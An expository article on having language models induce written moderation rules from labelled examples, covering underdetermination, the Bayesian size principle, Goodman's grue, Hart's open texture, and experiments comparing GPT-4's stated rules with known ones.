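# Inducing written rules from examples so that operators can audit them

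## How a model turns examples into a written rule

Rule induction is the task of stating a general rule that accounts for a set of cases. Language models can do it in ordinary prose. Given some forum posts marked "remove" and others marked "keep", a model will write a sentence that separates the two groups. This is useful to operators, the people or organisations that customize an AI system for their users or community. An operator usually has a norm in mind, a standard for what to allow and what to refuse, but may never have put it into words. It is often easier to provide a few cases with the right verdicts. The model can then write a rule that accounts for those cases, called an induced rule, which is short enough for the operator to read and dispute.

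### Customizing by example

Example-based customization means adapting a model by giving it cases with verdicts instead of a stated rule. The simplest way is to put the cases in the prompt. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this with posts from the social network Bluesky. Every query included ten past moderation decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts. On a random sample, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.59 (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged). The same model scored 0.60 when given about 3,000 words of written policy instead, so for that model the examples performed about as well as the policy but cost 2.7 times as much.

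Larger collections need other methods. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that keeps 40,000 labelled cases in a library. For each new post, the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label. The older and more common method is to train a classifier on the cases, which encodes them in the classifier's weights.

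An operator might start from examples partly because people recognise a violation before they can define it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build filters for YouTube comments in three ways: by labelling comments, by writing rules, and by prompting a language model. Prompting generally produced better filters sooner, though participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive but ill-defined. The researchers suggest that future tools could propose prompts from a user's labels, which is a form of rule induction.

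The Xiaohongshu system is easier to audit one verdict at a time than as a whole. A reviewer can trace any verdict to the precedents that voted for it and read the rationale stored with each one. But nobody can read 40,000 cases and work out the standard they jointly enforce, especially as each case has its own similarity threshold, which sets how similar a new case must be for the precedent to apply. Policy changes are also hard to follow. In the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, one policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts, and an auditor with only the two sets of labels would have to infer how the policy had changed.

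A trained classifier is harder still to inspect. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples under a written policy, but the classifier gets only the examples and has to infer the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common. The inferred policy is stored in its weights, where no one can read it. OpenAI's alternative is a model that takes a written policy as input when it is used. But OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, so telling every operator to write a policy does not solve the inspection problem.

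### Eight posts and three rules

Suppose the operator of a cycling forum wants to ban undisclosed advertising and, instead of writing that down, supplies eight decided posts.

| Post | Shop link | Account age | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller praises his own bike light as if he were a customer | yes | 2 days | removed |
| A paid reviewer recommends a saddle without mentioning the payment | yes | 1 day | removed |
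| A shop owner asks which tyres to buy, then "discovers" her own shop | yes | 5 days | removed |
| A marketer passes on a discount code as a friend's tip | yes | 3 days | removed |
| A question about a noisy chain | no | 4 years | kept |
| A report of a weekend ride | no | 2 years | kept |
| A complaint about a broken pump | no | 6 years | kept |
| A member describes the bags she sews and sells, and says they are hers | no | 3 years | kept |

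At least three rules fit all eight posts:

- Remove posts that advertise something without disclosing the poster's interest in it.
- Remove posts that link to a shop.
- Remove posts from accounts less than a month old.

The three rules give different results once the forum gets different posts. If a long-standing member answers a question about chains with a link to a shop, only the shop-link rule removes the answer. If a newcomer asks how to mend a puncture, only the account-age rule removes the question. If a ten-year member praises a helmet without including a link or mentioning that the maker pays him, only the advertising rule removes the post.

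When several different rules fit all the given examples, the rule is underdetermined. *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of the field (He and Chen, 2025), illustrates underdetermination with a wet floor, which either a leaking pipe or a spilled drink could explain. The shop-link and account-age rules are misstatements, meaning that they differ from the norm in a way that changes the verdict on some cases. All three rules fit the eight posts, so the posts can't show which rules are misstatements, though the three need not be equally probable.

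### From logic programs to prose

Long before language models could write rules, computer scientists developed inductive logic programming, which constructs rules in first-order logic from examples and background knowledge. It needs symbols as input, so a person would first have to encode each forum post as a list of facts such as "has a shop link" or "new account". If nobody encoded disclosure, the method could not find the operator's norm. The method is also sensitive to wrong labels, because the final rules have to satisfy every input fact.

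*Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task of inducing natural-language rules from natural-language facts. Its dataset pairs rules with texts that support them, about 1,200 pairs in all, with several texts for each rule. Passages on the Venus flytrap, the pitcher plant and the sundew, for example, support the rule that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. One language model, the proposer, wrote candidate rules. Four others checked whether a candidate agreed with the facts, agreed with reality, went beyond the facts, and was more than trivial. Human evaluators judged 45% of the unfiltered rules good, compared with 70% of the rules that passed the checkers after the checkers had some training. The checkers also rejected almost half of the good rules. The proposer had only 6 billion parameters, which is very small by later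 standards, but later systems still separate proposing rules from checking them.

### Propose, test, revise, test again

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, give the clearest formal account of the procedure. Let $S$ be the set of given cases, each an input $x$ with its right verdict $y$. The proposer reads $S$ and writes several candidate rules. An executor, which may be a model, a program or a voting scheme, then applies each candidate $h$ to the given cases. Writing $I(h)(x)$ for the verdict that the executor reaches on $x$ under rule $h$, the score of the rule is the share of given cases it gets right:

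$$s(h) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[I(h)(x) = y]$$

The highest-scoring rule goes back to the proposer with a list of its failures, each showing the input, the expected verdict and the verdict the rule produced. The loop ends when a rule fits every given case or the process reaches its round limit. Qiu and colleagues used at most three rounds, with up to five candidates in each. The score depends on both the rule and the executor, since another executor may apply the same rule differently.

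On the cycling forum, a first candidate might be "remove posts that mention a product", which wrongly removes the posts about the broken pump and the handmade bags. Narrowing it to "posts that promote a product" keeps the pump post but still removes the one about the bags. Adding an exception for posters who disclose their interest makes the rule match all eight verdicts. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, a 2026 paper on instructions for labelling text, builds this kind of revision into its prompts. The prompts require the model to write one general IF/THEN principle, state explicitly when it does not apply, and avoid changes that would flip cases already known to be right. In the forum example, the proposer could also have ended the loop by writing the shop-link rule, which needs no exception.

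Real systems also filter the proposed rules. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the proposer 20 cases at a time and ask for five rules. The executor can answer that a rule does not apply to a case, and the system discards any rule that applies to fewer than 20% of cases. This removes rules tailored to one or two cases, but it could also remove rules a moderator needs. Human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts unsafe, so a rule that applied only to those posts would be discarded unless someone first balanced the sample.

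None of this involves looking for counterexamples beyond the cases supplied. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) tested 12 models in games where a model proposes its own examples and learns whether they satisfy a hidden rule. Models that tried to refute their own hypothesis consistently outperformed those that mainly sought confirmation. A model that tried to refute its own rule would ask the cycling operator about the newcomer with the puncture.

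A rule that survives is then tested on held-out cases, which have known verdicts but which the proposer has not seen. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, measured the effect of this step. Their system writes text-matching patterns that find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Patterns written in a single pass scored an F1 of 74.2 on items with a regular format, such as dates, and 7.4 on items defined by meaning, such as names of people and organisations. Revising the patterns against their failures raised the score on items defined by meaning to 38.2 but lowered the score on regular-format items to 63.2, because the revisions fitted little beyond those failures. When the system accepted only revisions that held up on held-out text, the scores rose to 44.4 and 83.5 respectively. These are single runs, and repeats vary by about 3 points, which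 is less than the differences here.

Held-out cases have two weaknesses. First, a system that consults them at every revision gradually fits them too, so Yang, Xu and colleagues keep a further portion of the data for one final test. Second, and worse for an auditor, held-out cases share any accidental patterns in the collection they came from. If every advertiser in the forum's archive used a new account, the account-age rule will do very well on held-out advertisements, even if advertisers elsewhere use old accounts.

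The last step is to show the rule to the operator, who may catch errors that the held-out examples miss. One RuleChef pattern for quantities matched only two held-out passages, both correctly, but its F1 on the test texts was 5.7 because it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. Kovács and colleagues read the pattern, saw the fault and added one sentence of feedback, after which F1 rose to 35.6. They had built the system and knew what to look for, but an ordinary operator may not know this.

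### What an audit of the rule examines

What an operator learns from reading a rule depends on how the rule is used. If it serves as an instruction, a model follows it in place of the examples. The operator can then read the same text the model follows, and editing it can change the next verdict. But it remains uncertain how the model will interpret the rule. Lu and colleagues point out that models guided by rules can return different verdicts on the same post under the same prompt. In the RLIE experiments, giving a model the whole set of induced rules to follow had mixed results and often lowered accuracy, while a weighted sum of the verdicts from each rule was more accurate and more stable. A rule that passed its tests with one model therefore needs testing again if a different model will apply it.

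The operator can also have the rule turned into code. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had a model write candidate rules in English, translate them into Python programs, run these on the given examples and repair the ones that failed. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a model write rules directly as code, producing one short function per round from a sample weighted towards the cases that earlier rules got wrong. The classifier adds up the weights of the rules that match a case, plus a constant, and the sign of the total determines the verdict. The median number of rules was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the set-up, and no language model runs when the classifier decides a case. An auditor can read the whole classifier, but needs to read the weights as well as the rules.

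Requiring code, however, favours rules that are easy to test. A shop link or an account's age takes one line of code to check, whereas an undisclosed interest takes judgement, so on the cycling forum this requirement would push the proposer towards the two misstatements. The RuleChef results are consistent with this, since its patterns did better than direct prompting of a language model on items with a regular format and worse on items defined by meaning. Code rules can also leave many cases uncovered. On a set of bank customers' queries, 126 learned rules covered only 62.5%. RuleChef can pass the rest to a language model, but the code then accounts for only part of what the system does.

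Finally, the rule may be only a description, while the model goes on working from the examples in its prompt or from tuned weights. Inverse Constitutional AI produces such descriptions by condensing people's preference judgments into a short list of principles. Editing the rule then changes nothing in the system, and the model may not be following any single rule. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate invented commands into sequences of actions, working directly from examples. It got 61.7% of the individual answers right but made at least one error in every task, which it would not have done if it had applied one correct rule throughout.

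An auditor therefore has to check whether the rule matches both the norm and what the system does. Only the operator, or verdicts the operator has already given, can settle whether it matches the norm. Its match with the system is called faithfulness, which is how well the rule predicts the system's verdicts, including those on unusual inputs. If the rule is code that decides every case, it matches the system by definition. Otherwise the rule is only a description, and somebody has to run the system on new cases and compare its verdicts with the rule's predictions.

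In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts under a hidden prompt. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote a prompt that might have produced them. The researchers scored the written prompt by comparing its labels on held-out texts with the hidden prompt's. They compared labels rather than wording because a model can write something that sounds like the rule without being able to apply it to new texts.

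Suppose a model tuned on the cycling forum's eight posts has actually learned to remove posts from new accounts. The induced rule "remove posts from accounts less than a month old" would misstate the forum's norm but describe the model correctly, and the operator would probably spot the fault at once. If the induced rule were "remove undisclosed advertising" instead, the operator would approve it, and the model would keep removing newcomers' questions about punctures.

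## Why a handful of examples does not settle the rule

No set of eight posts could have determined the cycling forum's rule. Suppose 20 more posts are waiting for a decision. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to sort them into "remove" and "keep", and all of them are consistent with the eight verdicts the operator has already given. Most of these sortings would take a bizarre rule to describe, but a bizarre rule can fit the examples as well as a sensible one. Examples usually leave the rule underdetermined in this way, so a learner who prefers one fitting rule to another must be relying on something other than fit.

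### Goodman's emeralds

Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument that a handful of examples does not settle the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents as a problem for a gemologist. Every emerald the gemologist examined before some time $t$ was green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it was examined before $t$ and is green, or was not examined before $t$ and is blue. The examined emeralds are therefore all grue as well as green, and they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations conflict over the first emerald examined after $t$, which must be blue if it is grue.

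Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on the language one starts from. Goodman gave this answer to the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ that are blue, and to all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman proposed that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past generalisations. This describes how people choose among rules that fit the examples, but does not show that they choose correctly. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, and that this symmetry defeats what was new in the argument.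 The older observation that a past pattern can continue in many ways still stands, and is reason enough for an operator to worry.

The forum's version of grue is the rule "remove undisclosed advertising posted before today, and any shop link posted from today on". This rule fits the eight posts and will do as well on held-out cases as the plain advertising rule, because every case with a known verdict dates from before today. A proposer is unlikely to write it, but only because proposers already prefer familiar concepts. Experiments with a known rule can measure how strong that preference is.

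More ordinary misstatements resemble another of the encyclopedia's examples. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men there are third sons. The copper generalisation also implies that an object that isn't copper would conduct if it were, whereas a man would not become a third son by walking into the room. An operator can test an induced rule the same way, by asking whether a removed post would have stayed up if its author had joined the forum years earlier.

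### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Probability theory gives a way to compare rules that all fit. Let $D$ be the examples and $h$ a candidate rule. The learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, the probability that $h$ is the norm before seeing any examples. The likelihood $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability of getting these examples if $h$ is the norm. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of $h$ once the examples are in:

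$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, so their posteriors add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on where the examples came from. Suppose the operator draws $n$ posts at random from the posts that the norm covers. If $h$ is the norm and covers $N$ posts, each example had a $1/N$ chance of being drawn, so the likelihood is $(1/N)^n$. If $h$ fails to cover any one of the examples, the likelihood is zero. Narrow rules therefore have a higher likelihood than broad ones when both fit, and their advantage multiplies with every example, which is called the size principle. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one and rolls it 12 times without ever getting more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but they are about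 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Three candidate rules fit all eight posts on the cycling forum: remove any post with a shop link, remove undisclosed advertising, and remove shop links from new accounts. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that a ban on undisclosed advertising is by far the most plausible, and that the four removed posts are random draws from the posts the norm covers. The four kept posts hardly help the learner choose between the rules, since all three keep them.

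| Candidate rule | Posts covered | Prior | After four removed posts | After a fifth, from an old account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shop link | 20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undisclosed advertising | 10 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Shop link from a new account | 5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0 |

The new-account rule gets a weight of $0.05 \times (1/5)^4 = 0.00008$, against $0.65 \times (1/10)^4 = 0.000065$ for the advertising rule and about 0.000002 for the shop-link rule. Dividing each weight by their total gives the posteriors. So the accidental rule takes the lead, although the learner began by thinking it 13 times less probable than the intended one. (The formula lets the operator draw the same post twice. If all four draws have to be different posts, the accidental rule does better still, at 0.76.)

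More posts of the same kind make the accidental rule more probable. It covers half as many posts as the advertising rule, so each further advertisement from a new account doubles its odds. A fifth such post would raise its probability to 0.71, and eight in all would raise it to 0.95. But if the fifth removed post is an undisclosed advertisement with a shop link from an old account, it eliminates the accidental rule and raises the probability of the intended rule to 0.99.

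If half of the forum's undisclosed advertisements come from new accounts, four random draws will all come from new accounts only one time in 16. A learner who believes the draws are random therefore has good reason to suspect a narrower norm. But operators may not draw at random. If an operator picks the most blatant advertisements, and those all come from new accounts, the operator will produce this misleading set every time.

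### When the operator did not sample from the rule

Now suppose the operator took the next eight posts in the moderation queue and judged each one, so the norm had no influence on which posts arrived. Given those posts, a rule that fits them all predicts the eight verdicts with certainty, whether it covers five posts or twenty. The likelihood is therefore 1 for all three candidates, the size principle no longer applies, and the posteriors stay at the priors of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The old-account advertisement still eliminates the accidental rule, but it raises the intended rule's probability only to 0.68, because nothing now counts against the broad shop-link rule.

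Psychologists call sampling strong when the examples are drawn from the things the rule covers, and weak when they are picked for other reasons and then labelled. The same examples can favor one rule over another far more under strong sampling than under weak. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* describes a case in which a teacher takes two animals, a dog and a wolf, from a list of species that produce a substance called leptine. That pair is nearly 20,000 times as probable if the list consists of 36 canines as it is if the list consists of 5,000 mammals. If someone had instead picked a dog and a wolf for other reasons and then tested them for leptine, the two hypotheses would have predicted the result equally well.

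The operator's method of choosing examples is part of the evidence, but a file that stores only posts and verdicts doesn't record it. To judge whether a narrow induced rule deserves any trust, an auditor has to ask the operator where the posts came from.

### How people infer norms from violations

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has tested whether people reason in this way. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words, can also explain some fine moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Cases of causing harm are a subset of cases of causing or allowing it, so a learner who hears only about people who caused harm should favour the narrower prohibition. *Learning social rules* (2016), a Judgment Misguided blog post about this work, describes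 experiments in which participants saw violations where someone's action brought about an outcome. Participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants drew the narrower conclusion even from a single violation, when the principle should have little effect. They suggest that people have learned from experience that most rules forbid acts, and apply this "overhypothesis", a general expectation about what rules are like, to new rules. To test this, they taught participants either three rules against allowing an outcome or three rules against producing one. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to read a new rule the same way, and learning three such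 rules had more effect than learning one. In a further study, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. A learner's prior therefore depends partly on the rules they learned earlier, so two learners with different histories can infer different rules from the same cases.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly and also asked people to write the rule down. They showed 480 adults an island, inhabited in most versions by two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Some members of each group wore ribbons. Participants then saw four ribbon-wearers from one group and were told that each was breaking the rule. The rule could forbid ribbons for that group only or for everyone. By the size principle, four violations should be strong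 evidence of a rule for that group alone if the group is small, and much weaker evidence if it is large. The "predicted" column below gives the probability that a Bayesian learner with equal priors would assign to a rule for everyone.

| Size of the group that supplied the violations | Predicted | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | under 1% | 28% |
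| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

People moved in the predicted direction but read the rule far more broadly than predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone, but a fixed prior can't quite explain the results. If we treat the shares of participants as probabilities, the prior odds for a universal rule would have to be about 240 to 1 to explain the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to explain the last. People seem to respond to the size of the group much more weakly than the formula requires. Careless answers may explain some of this, because in about one answer in ten, participants failed to apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the same group. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged seven and eight behaved much like the adults, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever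 the group's size.

The written answers are the closest human parallel to an induced rule. When the two groups were the same size, about a third of the rules that adults wrote applied to everyone, like "no hats allowed", and the rest applied to only one group. The adults had all seen the same kind of evidence, but the two kinds of rule they wrote conflict for half the islanders.

The rule people infer also depends on whether they know how the examples were picked. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the set-up made strong sampling explicit, though even then not consistently. May points out that many everyday wrongs are things left undone, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones.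 The forum's norm is partly of this kind, because posters break it by leaving something out.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task in which people work out from labelled shapes what makes an object "wudsy". The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models that had previously best explained it, but the two made different predictions about which rules people infer. Bayes' rule is therefore best read as a standard for what the examples support, not as a description of what a proposer does with them.

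### What a clean test proves

A flawed rule can still fit every example, and we can calculate how likely that is. If a rule gives the wrong verdict on 10% of cases, the chance that it gets eight random cases right is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If a proposer writes 100 rules with this error rate, about 43 of them will fit all eight cases.

The same reasoning gives the number of held-out cases an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more, and accepts a chance $\delta$ of being fooled. A rule with error rate $\varepsilon$ passes $n$ random cases with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $K$ candidates, the chance that some bad one passes is at most $K$ times as large. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

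$$n \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

To be 95% confident that one fixed rule errs on no more than 5% of cases, an auditor needs to test it on 59 held-out cases and find no mistakes. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the number to 299. Choosing among 100 candidate rules takes about 150 cases at the 5% limit, so a wide search requires relatively few extra test cases, as long as the proposer finishes it before looking at them. If the proposer revises rules after seeing the held-out cases, these counts no longer apply.

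"95% confidence" here means that a rule with an error rate of 5% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The error rate covers all cases together, so it can hide a bad failure. For example, a rule that removes nothing would err on only the 2.7% of random Bluesky posts that were unsafe, which is well under 5% even though the rule misses every violation. An operator who cares about both missed violations and wrongful removals should draw one sample from posts that should be removed and another from posts that should stay up.

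A few examples are more likely to settle the rule of a puzzle than a norm. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang and colleagues found that programs which reproduced all the given examples almost always handled new ones correctly too. This is likely because each example in their grid puzzles requires a program to produce an entire grid of coloured cells, which a wrong program will hardly ever do by luck. A moderation verdict has only two possible values, so random guessing would match eight verdicts once in 256 tries on average. A good record on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a proposer can recover a norm from the same number of cases.

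### Cases that separate the candidates

The operator can narrow down the candidate rules much faster by choosing cases on which they disagree. Suppose a newcomer answers a question about chains with a link to a shop in which she has no financial interest. The shop-link rule and the new-account rule would both remove her answer, but the advertising rule would keep it. If the operator keeps it, that one decision eliminates the first two rules. Another typical advertisement from a new account wouldn't eliminate either of them, because all three rules would remove it.

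This kind of elimination works however the operator came by the case. The newcomer's post is just as informative if the operator invented it, whereas the size principle needs random draws from the norm's own cases. Elimination can also take far fewer cases. A verdict that splits the remaining candidates evenly rules out half of them, so if one of 100 candidates is the norm, verdicts on seven well-chosen cases can be enough to find it, compared with about 150 random cases for the guarantee above.

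Seven contrasting cases can identify the forum's norm only if it is among the 100 candidate rules. If the norm concerns disclosure and the proposer never thought of that, the cases will pick out the least inaccurate of 100 wrong rules. Hand-picked cases also can't give an error rate, because they are deliberately unlike the forum's usual traffic. An operator who can manage both would use contrasting cases to choose the rule and random cases to test it.

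Good teachers may choose an example of a pattern by thinking about what a learner would conclude from it. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* compares this account with one in which people pick any example that fits the pattern. An operator who wants to choose examples by anticipating the learner's conclusions needs to know which wrong rules the learner is considering. The operator can see them if the proposer shows every candidate rule that fits the examples, instead of only the best one.

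### Teaching by example and by stated rule

Lawyers have long faced the same choice between examples and rules, in the form of precedent and legislation. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), compares the two. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or how fast he moves, whether the hat must go under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. He manages because he knows roughly what adults care about and what sort of occasion this is. This knowledge plays the same role as the prior in Bayes' rule.

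Hart argues that the first boy, who is given words that pick out the features that count, has a much less secure advantage than he seems to. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Rules of interpretation cannot remove such doubts, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture. In unclear cases, a stated rule works much as an example does, because somebody has to decide whether the new case is enough like the plain ones. The wording still helps by limiting which resemblances count.

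"Remove undisclosed advertising", for example, plainly covers the marketer with the discount code. It is less clear whether it covers a member who praises a pump that the maker sent her free, or one whose brother owns the shop. Different models applying the rule may well decide such cases differently.

Hart traces open texture to two human limits. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. The second limit restricts what rule induction can achieve. If the operator has never considered free samples, the examples cannot convey a settled norm about them, because none exists, and an induced rule that covers free samples cannot misstate one. More verdicts from the archive won't help, because the archive doesn't contain the answer. The operator has to decide, and a written rule at least shows where a decision is missing.

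Hart warns against closing such gaps by tightening the rule, a habit he calls formalism. Formalism makes outcomes predictable, but it does so by settling future cases "in the dark", before anyone has seen what is at stake in them. If an auditor of the forum asked for a rule that defines an interest as a payment of money, the rule would let through every reviewer who receives free bicycles from a manufacturer instead.

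## Experiments in which the true rule is known

The cycling forum's operator never wrote its norm down, so there is no original to compare an induced rule with. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the rule themselves. They label some examples with a rule such as "blue circles", ask a model to work out the rule, and compare its answer with the original. In the better designs, they also check that the examples eliminate every alternative, so that a wrong answer is due to the model and not to underdetermination.

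### Proposing rules and applying them

Two studies from 2023 each found a gap between GPT-4's ability to write a rule and its ability to use it. Their scores are out of date because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but later studies have found versions of the same gap.

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules in English for each puzzle, condensed them to 8, and wrote 8 programs for each. It then had three rounds to repair programs that failed on the given pairs. It solved 30% of the puzzles this way, compared with 17% when it answered directly from the examples and 23% when it wrote programs without first stating a rule.

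Human annotators found a correct rule among the 64 candidates for 49 of the puzzles. Condensing the candidates sometimes dropped the correct rule or made it vague. When the annotators picked out the correct rule, GPT-4 turned it into a working program for 33 of those 49 puzzles. Without programs, stating a rule hardly helped. GPT-4 solved 19% of the puzzles, whether it worked from its own rule or from one a person had written.

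*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* tested the loop of proposing and revising rules on four kinds of task. The table gives the share of tasks in which GPT-4 got every test item right.

| Task | Direct answers | GPT-4 checks its own work | GPT-4 writes rules, a program applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find which objects set off a machine | 28% | 32% | 59% |
| Translate invented commands into actions | 0% | 0% | 85% |
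| Transform lists of numbers | 40% | 52% | 61% |
| Transform small coloured grids | 14% | 9% | 15% |

Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had written to new items. On the invented commands, its score fell from over 80% to almost zero. An operator who read those rules would have found most of them correct, but a system that relied on GPT-4 to follow them would have failed. Proposing more candidate rules did not always help. On the same task, proposing one rule per round gave 95%, while proposing five gave 85%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that picking the best of five on the given examples favoured rules that fitted only those examples.

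In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) studied how stating a rule, following a rule and learning directly from examples are related. In one task, models got five examples of a linear function such as $f(x) = 20x - 13$, although two are enough to determine it. GPT-4-turbo gave the right output 30% of the time from the examples alone and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the formula. For the older GPT-3.5, the correlation between finding the right formula and answering correctly from the examples was practically zero. So a model that answers correctly may be unable to state the rule behind its answers.

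Their second task was an invented language of colour words. GPT-4-turbo worked out the word for "blue" 87% of the time, while GPT-3.5 worked out a word meaning "repeat twice" 15% of the time. GPT-4-turbo translated better with its own word meanings, some of them wrong, than with the true grammar, so an operator can't infer from a model's improved performance that an induced rule is right. On Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers, the models got no more than 5 of 18 grammatical features right.

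Newer work suggests that models still struggle to put rules into words on hard problems. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) used puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers how a language works from a few translated phrases. Both models tested scored much lower when they repeatedly revised their own rules, often lower than on the plain puzzle. The paper's explanation is that a written rule leaves out small but necessary details, and that each revision loses more of them. The revision loop in general therefore needs some check other than the model's opinion of its own rule.

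### How a consistent model can be consistently wrong

Loo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stated rules with true ones. They used the "wudsy" task, in which objects come in three colours, three shapes and three sizes, and a hidden rule decides which are wudsy. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only "and", "or", "not" and similar operators applied to an object's own features. The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

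GPT-4 received small sets of objects one at a time, about 75 objects in total for each rule. At each step it had the correct labels for the earlier sets, stated the rule it had inferred, and labelled the next set. The researchers turned its stated rules into code to compute which objects each rule covered. They compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian learner, a program that builds rules from logical operators and ranks them by Bayes' rule. They treated the learner's most probable rule as its stated rule.

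| | GPT-4, simple rules | Bayesian learner, simple rules | GPT-4, rules about the set | Bayesian learner, rules about the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Known labels that the stated rule explains | 90.1% | 95.7% | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| New labels that agree with the stated rule | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter | 93.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% |

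GPT-4 ended with a rule equivalent to the true one for 15 of the 34 simple rules, and the Bayesian learner did so for 28. Loo and colleagues counted a rule as equivalent if it explained every known label. This is a fair test because there are only 27 possible kinds of object, and 75 random draws would include nearly all of them.

GPT-4 did worst on exclusive-or rules, which cover anything with exactly one of two features. For "circle or blue, but not both", its final rule was "large green or medium yellow circles". Everything that rule covers is wudsy, but it leaves out the small circles and every blue triangle and rectangle. GPT-4 seems to have listed combinations it had seen instead of finding what they had in common. A forum could easily have an exclusive-or norm. If sellers must use a "seller" tag and nobody else may, moderators remove posts that have the tag or a seller as author, but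 not both.

The comparison is less unfavourable to GPT-4 than it looks, for two reasons. First, the Bayesian learner started with the right kind of building blocks, including an "if and only if" operator that makes exclusive-or easy to express, whereas GPT-4 had to come up with the form of the rule as well as its content. Second, nobody knows how people would score, because the descriptions that participants in the original experiment gave of their rules were too unspecific to analyse. People did label 93.2% of the late objects correctly under the simple rules, almost exactly GPT-4's figure.

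The 96.3% and the 44.1% can both be true because consistency compares the stated rule with the model's own labels, while equivalence compares it with the experimenters' rule. When the true rule was "blue circles", GPT-4 stated "large and blue". Those two rules disagree on only 4 of the 27 kinds of object: the small and medium blue circles, and the large blue triangle and rectangle. A model that always followed "large and blue" would be 100% consistent and would label about 85% of objects correctly, but it would have the wrong rule. If a model misinterprets the examples, its stated rule and its labels will share the same mistake.

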